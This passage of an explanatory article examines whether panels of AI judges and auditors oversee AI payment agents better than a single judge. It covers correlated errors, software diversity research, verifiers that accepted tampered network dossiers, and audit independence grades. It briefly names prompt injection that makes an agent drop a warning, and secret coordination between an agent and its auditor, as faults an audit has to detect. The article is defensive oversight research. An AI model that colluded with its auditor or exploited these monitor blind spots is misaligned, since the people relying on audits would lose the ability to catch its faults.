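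The 4.6% is also an upper limit on γ. The correlation between pairs shows how often two evaluators miss the same fault, but not whether a third would miss it too. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who credit this point to Taiko Toeda, compare the common-cause model with one that has the same miss rate and the same correlation between pairs, but in which faults range smoothly from easy to hard and none is certain to be missed.

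| Evaluators | Faults that all miss, common-cause model | Faults that all miss, varying-difficulty model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

A company that has compared its evaluators only in pairs can't tell which column describes them. In the first column, a third evaluator is almost useless, while in the second it catches about a third of the faults the first two missed, and more evaluators would catch more. To find out which applies, the company has to run three or more evaluators on payments it already knows to be faulty and count the faults they all miss. Three evaluators may not be enough, because a model with a γ of 1% also fits the figures for one and two evaluators and gives a miss rate of 3.33% for three, close to the 3.20% in the table. With larger panels, the company can better tell whether the miss rate levels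 off.

Even as an upper limit, 4.6% is high by engineering standards, because it would mean that shared causes account for 46% of an evaluator's misses. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the expected share under the safety standard IEC 61508 is roughly 0.5% to 5% for electronic systems built to differ from one another. The 46% is based on a correlation among AI judges rating text, so the share may be higher or lower for auditors of agents.

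### Correlated votes and strategic votes

Condorcet's theorem can fail when votes are correlated or when voters have a reason to vote against their own judgement. Different researchers studied these two problems in the 1990s, and their results are easy to confuse.

According to Pivato, the economist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority's accuracy still approaches 100% if the average correlation between voters is small enough. Kaniovski adds that the larger the group, the less correlation the result allows. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for a panel whose correlation stays at 0.44 as it grows.

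In 1993 Ladha proved a version for voters who are statistically interchangeable, meaning that swapping any two of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Pivato explains that this is equivalent to having a hidden common factor that sets everyone's accuracy in each case, as the clear and misleading invoices did above. Ladha and Sven Berg also studied groups in which opinions spread from one voter to the next. Accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows in one of their models but not in another, where the group is still more reliable than an individual.

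Kohli cites *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) as evidence that correlated voters can do worse than individuals, but the paper's main result is about strategic voting. Even when all the voters want the group to be right, it may not be rational for each of them to vote for the answer that their own evidence supports.

Suppose three evaluators are each right 70% of the time, half the invoices are faulty, and one objection is enough to stop a payment. The third evaluator's evidence suggests a fault, but their objection changes the outcome only if the other two have approved the payment. If they have, there is a 70% chance that the invoice is sound, even after counting the third evaluator's evidence. An evaluator who cares only about the panel's decision might therefore approve the payment despite having doubts. If all three reasoned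 this way, the panel would approve faulty invoices that every one of them had doubted. The reasoning is flawed in that case, because it assumes that the other two voted on their own evidence.

Under majority rule, the third vote matters only when the other two disagree and cancel out, so the third evaluator can follow their own evidence. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a well-chosen voting rule can make honest voting rational again. *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (McLennan, 1998) shows that if honest voting would make a group more accurate than its members, some stable pattern of strategic voting would too.

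An evaluator votes strategically only if it knows the voting rule and gives more weight to the panel's decision than to the accuracy of its own verdict. A company can reduce the incentive to do so by scoring each evaluator on its own verdicts. A program that runs the three-way match doesn't vote strategically, since it flags the missing chairs under any voting rule.

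## Do panels of AI judges beat the best single judge?

A panel can be more accurate than its average member but less accurate than its best one, so a report that a panel beat a single judge means little unless we know which judge it was.

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an early and much-cited case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They compared GPT-4, then the usual AI judge, with three smaller models from different companies: Command R from Cohere (where the researchers worked), Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. In one set of tests, each judge saw a factual question, the correct answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model was right. The table shows how closely the verdicts matched those of human graders on three collections of questions, measured by Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

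| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three collections and cost between a seventh and an eighth as much. Part of the margin came from GPT-4's instructions. When the researchers told GPT-4 not to "overthink", its score on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, about level with the panel's weakest member.

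Kohli, whose study of nine judges supplied the effective-vote figures above, describes this as a comparison with the average judge, but the results list every member, so the panel can also be compared with the best one. The panel beat its best member by 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA, and lost to Haiku by 0.006 on HotpotQA. Its clearest win was in ranking chatbots, where its correlation with the public's ranking was 0.92, against 0.88 for the best member. There is a good case here for replacing one expensive judge with several cheap ones. The case for using all three cheap judges instead of only the best of them is weaker, because one costs less than three.

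### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli tested a larger panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more likely of two hypotheses. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset, each labelled by 100 people, and counted the most common label as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses from the benchmark RewardBench, where one response in each pair is known to be better.

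| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's majority right | Best single judge right | Majority right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation. Each simulated judge makes the same kinds of errors as the real one, and more of them on items that people disagree about, but its errors are otherwise independent of the other judges'. The real panel scored well below the simulated one on every dataset. On MNLI, the real panel beat the best judge by two items in 1,000, fewer than the 11 items on which its vote was tied. On the other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

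Even when the judges all agreed, they were wrong more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence. Unanimous verdicts were still more accurate than split ones, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the remaining items.

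Most of the panel's information came from its first few members. Five judges had 1.96 effective votes on average, and adding four more raised that to only 2.18. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 models on the same three language tasks and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. Removing any one of six judges from Kohli's panel raised its accuracy on MNLI. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors often coincided with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

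Choosing judges from different developers helped little. On MNLI, the errors of two models from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for two models from different developers. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the remaining seven had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average panel of seven. The developer mattered somewhat more on RewardBench, where the difference in correlation was 0.11.

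Using different models instead of copies of one model matters more. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that had to say which of two answers was true. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies of one model and 0.40 for models from different families. Ten copies gave about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters.

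Changing the prompt or the temperature didn't make Kohli's judges more independent either. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature each left the panel with 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Kohli also tried replacing the simple majority with cleverer formulas:

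- Giving accurate judges more weight added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other datasets.
- The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone, gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI and lost 1.3 on MNLI.
- Weights that allowed for the correlations between judges raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1%, but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

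None of these formulas matched the best single judge on SNLI, AlphaNLI or RewardBench. If most of the judges make the same mistake, a formula has little basis for correcting it without advance information about which judge to trust.

### Picking the best judge in advance

Kohli used the same items to pick the best judge and to measure its accuracy. A company has to choose its judge before it knows the results, and the best judge changes from task to task. Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, came first on MNLI, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on SNLI and RewardBench. If a company had chosen Claude for its SNLI result, its judge would have been right on 68.3% of the MNLI items, against 72.0% for the panel. On MNLI the panel beat eight of its nine members by at least 1.9 points and the average member by 4.5.

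A company can test candidate judges on cases with known answers, but a small test can pick the wrong one. Suppose one judge assesses 72% of invoices correctly and another 70%, and exactly one of them is right on a fifth of the invoices. In a test on 100 invoices, the weaker judge will come out ahead about 29% of the time. If the true gap is six points instead of two, that falls to about 7%. A test is therefore more likely to pick the wrong judge when the gap is small, but choosing the weaker judge then adds few errors.

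Relying on a single judge is riskier when a judge that did well in one place does badly in another. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose each model's instructions and tested the models on the rest. The table shows agreement with the human marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more than small ones.

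| | Cambridge | Manchester Metropolitan | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.609 | 0.282 | 0.345 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.493 | 0.334 | 0.409 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.484 | 0.318 | 0.378 |
| Average of the three marks | 0.616 | 0.345 | 0.415 |

GPT-5.4 was the best of the three models at Cambridge and the worst at the other two universities. The average of the three did about as well as the best model at every university, without anyone having to know which model that was. Corsi and colleagues call this insurance. They found no statistically detectable difference between the best model and a weighted average at any of the universities. However, using all three models isn't always worthwhile. Gemini 3 Flash alone did about as well as the three together when measured by average distance from the human mark.

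Averaging the three models' marks could not correct the errors they shared. All three gave weak work too many marks and strong work too few. On average, assignments that human markers placed below 50 out of 100 received nearly 12 marks too many, and first-class assignments received nearly 12 too few. The models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with 18.8% if their errors had been independent.

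### Ambiguous items, newer models and simulated people

Some of the judges' errors in Kohli's data are debatable. At least 80% of the human annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and on 22 of those no label had the support of half the annotators. The 9.1% error rate for unanimous verdicts therefore probably overstates how often such a panel would be wrong about a question with a clear answer, such as whether 90 chairs arrived or 100.

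The correlation remains even when items are less ambiguous. The nine judges had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 clearer items and 1.99 on RewardBench, where every item has a fixed answer.

Newer models have since overtaken Kohli's judges, but studies from 2026 give similar results. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared three recent low-cost language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two of the faster, classifier-like judges mentioned earlier (Jev and Perplexity's Decider). Each judge scored texts such as student essays and chatbot replies against written criteria. The researchers also pooled the judges into juries that returned the median verdict. No jury was significantly more accurate than the best single judge, even when the language models used more reasoning or were replaced by more expensive models from the same companies.

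The language models repeated 96.0% of Jev's confident errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. They repeated 86.5% of the Decider's, compared with an expected 47.9%. Some of these shared errors may reflect habits of the human raters that the written criteria left out. The best judge also varied with the type of text, so the hindsight problem applies here too. Neither this study nor Corsi and colleagues' used the strongest models of late 2026.

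Kohli's comparison with people is less reliable. In it, panels of people have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. But Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels at random from the 100 that each item had received, so no fixed group of ten people judged all the items. Colleagues with the same training and manual might share more mistakes than randomly chosen strangers, so a company can't assume that a panel of its own clerks would have twice as many effective votes as a panel of AI judges.

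### Judges that favour similar models

Models other than Kohli's nine judges also tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

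Training may be one reason. Developers often train models to produce responses that people prefer. Begin and colleagues found that this kind of training raised the correlation between copies of a large model from 0.47 to 0.75, and between copies of a small one from 0.56 to 0.80.

Shared errors are a particular problem in judging, because a judge may accept a mistake that it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* demonstrated this by using a judge model's answers as the answer key for marking other models. Models less accurate than the judge received inflated scores, because mistakes they shared with the judge counted as correct. The inflation was greatest for models from the judge's own developer. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low, because they lost marks for correct answers to questions the judge got wrong.

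In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea with judges of written answers. Nine judges marked other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. One judge, the largest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, passed 71% of the answers from a small model in the same family and 67% of those from a larger Llama model. The small Qwen model was less accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, getting 41% right compared with the Llama model's 51%.

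The bias extended beyond model families. Across all the models, a judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more similar to its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this arises because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but Goel and colleagues still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy.

So it matters how similar a panel's judges are to the agent, as well as to one another. If all the judges tend to misread partial deliveries the way the invoice agent does, they will all approve its payment for the missing chairs. Both studies found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, so upgrading every judge may not increase the panel's advantage over its best member.

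### Voting on answers is a different task

Much of the evidence on AI voting comes from models that answer questions, and judging differs in two ways that affect a vote. On a multiple-choice question, wrong votes can scatter across several options, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Wrong yes-or-no verdicts always match. But checking an answer can be easier than producing one.

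In three of Kohli's four datasets, the models classify sentences rather than assess anyone's work, which is closer to answering questions than to judging. The exception is RewardBench, where the best judge also beat the panel. Kohli cautions that correlations may differ when judges evaluate open-ended writing or computer code. They may also differ for an agent's record of actions, which is even less like a pair of sentences.

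In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. The most popular answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and the average model, which was right about 75% of the time.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would have been right 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' view that the group has knowledge that voting doesn't use. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which is stronger evidence that their errors are correlated. Some of the hardest questions were unfair because they depended on a document the models hadn't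 received or a court ruling issued after their training.

In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) tried every trio from pools of 20 to 30 models. In each trio, another member could answer some question that the strongest member got wrong. Yet a majority vote beat the strongest member in only 9.95% of trios on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 4.68% on a test of common misconceptions and 0.61% on questions that required combining facts from several documents. On average, the vote was between 2.7 and 7.1 points less accurate than the strongest member.

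These percentages describe all possible trios, including many that nobody would choose. The pool for the general-knowledge test allowed models with accuracies from 40% to 92%, so two weak members could outvote a strong one. A company that picks three good judges should expect better odds, but Kim's results don't justify assuming that their vote will beat the best single judge.

### Where panels do win

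The largest gain by a panel over its best member comes from exam marking. In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 27 models mark 87 German law students' solutions to two cases, on a scale from 0 to 18. Panels of open models, which anyone can download and run, agreed with the expert marks better than their best member did, by up to 0.15 in quadratic weighted kappa. In Corsi and colleagues' study, the panel average never gained more than about 0.01.

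That figure is the largest of several gains, and it comes from a small set of scripts. The panels came closer to the strongest closed model but didn't beat it, so an examiner free to use any model would still have done better with that model alone. An examiner who can't send students' work to an outside company might prefer the panel.

Other legal researchers have adopted panels. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, takes the median of three judges' scores and cites the 0.15 gain as a reason. In *LEXam* (2025), another law exam benchmark, a panel of AI judges passed a statistical test for replacing any one of three legal experts on a sample of 50 answers. That result supports using the panel, but it doesn't show whether the panel's best member would have passed alone.

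One possible reason some panels win is that their judges are evenly matched. When one judge is clearly better, adding the others mostly makes the verdicts worse. On Natural Questions, Verga and colleagues' three small judges scored within 0.023 of one another, and the panel beat them all. On HotpotQA, Haiku scored 0.040 higher than the next member, and the panel did worse than Haiku alone.

It also matters whether the judges give scores or yes-or-no votes. If a script deserves 10 points and three judges give it 8, 10 and 13, the average is close to right because the low score offsets the high one. Yes-or-no votes can't cancel errors in this way. Averaging works only if the judges err in different directions, and Corsi and colleagues' judges mostly erred in the same direction.

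Giving judges a good reference to mark against may also help. Al Zubaer and colleagues saw the strongest gains when the judges had both a sample solution and a marking scheme. With the law set out for them, the judges may have shared fewer misconceptions, so that more of their errors were individual ones, which averaging can remove. Verga and colleagues' judges also had the correct answers when they marked factual questions. But written criteria alone are evidently not enough, since the judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* had them and their juries showed no clear gain. No study has yet varied these conditions one at a time to find out which matters most.

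Choosing different members can also improve a panel. Li and colleagues compared every possible panel of five or seven from their 32 models, on the three language tasks and a set of online comments that the judges checked for toxicity. The most accurate individual models never made the most accurate panel. Replacing one or two of them raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made its errors more varied. The models removed had individually ranked between 1st and 6th, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. Li and colleagues chose the replacements using the same items on which they scored the panels, so the gains may be smaller on new items.

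## What makes evaluators miss different things?

Li and colleagues improved their best panels by replacing strong models with weaker ones that made different mistakes. A company that wants the same benefit needs to know what makes mistakes differ. Software engineers have long studied this question through N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's output. The idea dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but writing a program several times was so expensive that the method stayed mostly within safety-critical systems. Language models have now made both extra versions and extra evaluators cheap.

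### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The case for N-version programming assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and had instructions not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before it counted as finished. The researchers then ran every version on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

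Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have coincided in only about 127. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. One Virginia version failed 323 times, and one particular California version failed in all of those cases too, although fewer than one shared failure would be expected by chance.

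About half the faults involved more than one version. For example, the program had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson blamed a gap in the students' grasp of geometry, not the specification, so students could make the same mistake without talking to each other.

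*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three software versions that decided by majority vote were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as the average single version. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, the groups would have been more than 600 times as reliable. Some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

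The programmers were students, no version was much longer than 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs. But according to Littlewood and his co-authors, later experiments also found that voting helped on average and that versions failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

### Why the same cases defeat separate evaluators

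Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained that programs can fail on the same inputs, even when their programmers have no contact, because some inputs are harder than others. They defined a function, written here as θ(x) (theta), that gives the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program would fail on input x. For evaluators, θ(x) is the chance that a randomly chosen evaluator of a certain kind, such as an AI judge, misses fault x.

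If a company picks two evaluators separately, the chance that both miss fault x is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging this over all the faults gives the mean of the squares, which always equals the square of the mean plus the variance:

**chance that both miss = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ**

The first term is what independence would predict. The second is zero only if every fault is equally hard to spot.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 faulty payments. The fault is easy to spot in 800 of them, and each judge misses 5% of these. It is hard to spot in the other 200, and each judge misses 30% of these. One judge therefore misses 40 easy faults and 60 hard ones, or 10% of the total. Two judges both miss 2 of the easy faults (800 × 0.05 × 0.05) and 18 of the hard ones (200 × 0.3 × 0.3). That makes 20, twice the 10 expected if their misses were independent across all 1,000 payments. The formula gives the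 same answer, since the squared mean and the variance of the miss rate are both 0.01 and add up to 0.02.

The two judges in this example share no software and never communicate. Their misses still coincide because a fault that the first judge misses is more likely to be hard. Hard faults make up 20% of all faults but 60% of those the first judge misses. The second judge's chance of missing a fault is therefore 10% overall, but 20% for a fault that the first judge missed.

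Very reliable evaluators have the same problem, because the overlap in their failures depends on how much the difficulty varies, not on how low it is. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input makes more than a tenth of the versions fail. Getting the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion would take five versions if failures were independent, but it takes 17 with this variation in difficulty.

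Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may be another reason why shared faults are common in finished programs, because it could remove the unusual mistakes and leave the ones that many people make. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike. Similarly, if a company adjusts all its AI judges until they do well on the same 100 invoices, each judge would improve, but they might all still miss any kind of fault that those invoices don't contain.

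### Evaluators with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies to evaluators of the same kind, which all find the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. For two kinds of evaluator, A and B, the chance becomes:

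**chance that both miss = (mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance of the two**

The covariance is positive if the same faults tend to be hard for both kinds of evaluator, and negative if faults that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair does better than two independent evaluators would.

Suppose the 200 faults that AI judges find hard in the example involve deliveries split over several receiving reports. Clerks find these easy but often miss invoices that repeat one paid months ago, which the judges find easy. Judges and clerks each miss 30% of the faults they find hard and 5% of the rest, or 10% overall.

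| Type of fault | Number | Two judges both miss | A judge and a clerk both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split deliveries | 200 | 18 | 3 |
| Repeated invoices | 200 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Other faults | 600 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 7.5 |

Replacing the second judge with a clerk who is no more accurate cuts the shared misses from 20 to between 7 and 8. These numbers are invented, and Littlewood and Miller proved only that such a result is possible. Finding out whether a real pair achieves it requires measuring which faults each kind of evaluator finds hard. That was impractical for software because it meant writing many versions of the same program. It is more practical for AI judges because a company can run dozens of them on the same set of known faults.

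A second evaluator's value therefore depends on what it misses as well as how much. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues reach the same conclusion about methods of finding software faults, which resemble evaluators, in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. The voting rule also matters. Littlewood and Miller worked out the best way to divide development methods among software versions for certain systems that need only one working version, which corresponds to letting a single objection stop a payment. They found no simple answer for two-out-of-three voting.

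Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether deliberately different software is worth having. Airbus used it in the flight controls of the A320. Boeing decided against it for the 777, according to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, because keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversations between software and system engineers. Those conversations help catch mistakes in the requirements that would otherwise affect every version. A company that keeps its evaluators apart could have a similar problem. If the payment policy is wrong, they may all apply it correctly without anyone raising the question that would have exposed the mistake.

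### What each kind of difference separates

A company can make its evaluators differ in several ways, and each leaves something in common.

| Change | What the evaluators no longer share | What they may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Another model family | Flaws particular to one developer's models | Similar training, the same documents and the same hard cases |
| Other instructions | Omissions and mistakes in one set of instructions | The model and the documents |
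| Other evidence | Errors and forgeries in one document | The model and its habits |
| Another employer | A manager who wants the payment approved | The model and the documents |
| A fixed program | The AI model | The documents, and a mistaken idea of what to check |

Using different model families is easy, but the gain is often small, as it was in Kohli's panel. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that agents from two vendors can also reach their data through the same connecting software. A fault in that software could mislead both agents.

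Rewording the instructions also did little for that panel. Giving each judge a different job is a bigger change. If one checks only quantities and another only bank details, they will miss different faults. But only one judge then looks for each fault, so the company has widened its search without gaining a second opinion on anything.

New evidence can help even when the evaluators are identical. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini describe a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. This arrangement tolerated 82% of software failures, because many failures occur only under particular conditions and the two copies rarely encountered those conditions at the same time. In another experiment, researchers slightly altered inputs on which some of Knight and Leveson's programs had failed, then reran the programs. The chance of failing again ranged from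 zero to 99%, depending on the fault.

In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) compared two ways of combining the judgments of AI evaluators that approve payments. At equal safety, counting votes blocked 7.4% of correct payments, while counting independent sources of evidence blocked only 0.9%.

An internal reviewer may notice that only 90 chairs arrived and say nothing, because the purchasing manager is also the reviewer's boss. An outside firm has less reason to keep quiet. But if it checks the payment with the same AI model and documents as the agent, it is likely to miss what the agent missed.

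### Checkers that aren't AI models

A fixed program shares no training with an AI agent, and this mattered a great deal in one recent test. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) studied AI agents that change computer network settings. Before accepting a change as complete, the system collects readings from the network's routers into a dossier, and an AI verifier decides whether they show that the change worked.

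The researchers took six sound dossiers and made four altered copies of each. Each copy had one visible defect:

- a reading was out of date;
- a result came from a command that the dossier didn't declare;
- a later reading contradicted an earlier one;
- a summary from monitoring software appeared as a router's own output.

Two verifiers, running on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, each judged every dossier three times. Both accepted all six sound dossiers and all 24 altered ones all three times. A fixed rule checker accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected all 24 altered ones.

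The checker's perfect score is unsurprising because the researchers wrote it to detect exactly those four kinds of defect, and it would have missed a fifth. The finding that a second AI verifier added nothing is more informative, but both models came from OpenAI and the dossiers covered only six situations. Larger models or clearer instructions about what to look for might have produced better results.

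Zhang and colleagues also tested 27 dossiers whose readings looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, belonged to another record or were out of date. This time the system's ordinary fixed checks covered those defects and rejected all 27 dossiers. Adding the AI verifier changed none of the decisions. The researchers conclude that fixed rules should handle any defect that people can define precisely, and that the benefit of their AI verifier remains unproven.

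Many requirements are hard to write as fixed rules because people state them in ordinary language. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the evaluation between a language model and a solver, a program that checks logical statements. The language model breaks a request into small facts and looks them up in the agent's record, except those that ordinary software can read directly. It also helps turn the request into logical conditions. The solver then checks whether the facts satisfy all the conditions.

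In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel from the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750, but it books the hotel from 15 March and the flight arrives on the 16th. An AI judge reading the whole record might overlook the one-day gap, but the solver will always find it once it has both dates and the rule.

Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.6% over AI judges working without the solver. The largest gains came in a test of whether agents had made up results. With Claude Opus 4.5, the method was 90% to 97% accurate, depending on which agent it was judging, compared with 61% to 71% for the same model as an ordinary judge. On everyday tasks such as ordering food and booking travel, the method beat the best alternative by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The alternatives included a judge that could write and run its own checking programs.

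Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the majority vote of three AI models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so any mistake shared by most of these models counted as correct. Human labels on a sample of the cases would make the results more convincing.

The solver also can't correct the facts it receives. If the language model misreads the receiving report and records that 100 chairs arrived, the solver will prove that $12,000 is the right payment. Zhou and colleagues traced most of the remaining errors to the language model's work in breaking down the request and extracting the facts. Their system therefore removes mistakes of logic but still depends on an AI model to read the documents correctly. A program that takes the quantity directly from the warehouse database avoids that dependence.

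### Grading how independent an auditor is

Evaluators can be independent in one respect and not in another, so Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three separate scales. The table simplifies their definitions.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What does it share with the agent? | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, instructions and tools | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
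| 1 | Another team with the same reporting line | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | The operator or the AI provider, but not the agent |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only before it commits the record |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No AI component, and no route to the data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produces the record |

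Evidence grades of 2 and 3 rely on signed records and countersigned logs. If a company won't reveal which model its agent or auditor uses, the second grade, for shared components, can't be higher than 1, because the unknown components may be shared. A clerk who repeats the check by hand shares no AI component with the agent, so the clerk can earn a 3. The clerk may still struggle with the same invoices as the agent, and a list of components wouldn't show this.

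The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three independence grades, because someone who wants an undeserved approval has to compromise only one kind of independence. The overall grade is 0 if the auditor uses the agent's own model and relies on the agent's own account, even if a regulator appointed the auditor.

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested this rule by calculating how often different audits would find and report a fault that the agent had missed. **They based their detection rates on assumed values, not on measurements of real audits.** For example, they assumed that 90% of the misses of an auditor from the agent's own model family share a cause with the agent's, and that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. They considered four types of fault: planted instructions that make the agent drop a warning, a duplicate invoice with a changed payee, a log that someone rewrites afterwards,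 and secret coordination between the agent and the auditor.

| Audit | Grades for control, components and evidence | Overall grade | Average detection | Detection of the hardest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, agent's model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 3.0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, agent's model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate components, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 46.5% | 0% |
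| Internal team, separate components, strongest evidence | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| Middling on all three scales | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 56.9% | 45.8% |
| Outside firm, separate components, strongest evidence | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 83.7% | 77.3% |

The two zeros in the last column don't depend on the chosen percentages, because they follow from the assumption that no auditor, however honest or skilled, can detect a rewritten log without tamper-evident records. The other figures are less certain. For example, the 77.3% in the bottom row falls to 45.8% if separate components help only with faults that fixed checks can settle, and do no better than another vendor's model on other faults.

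Taking the lowest grade is safer than taking the average. Across all 64 possible combinations of grades, the average overstated the protection against the hardest type of fault 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the lowest grade. Multiplying the three grades overstated it only 16% of the time and ranked the audits slightly better, but it understated the protection more often than the lowest grade did (34% compared with 23%). So the test supports using a cautious rule, but it doesn't show that the lowest grade is the best one.

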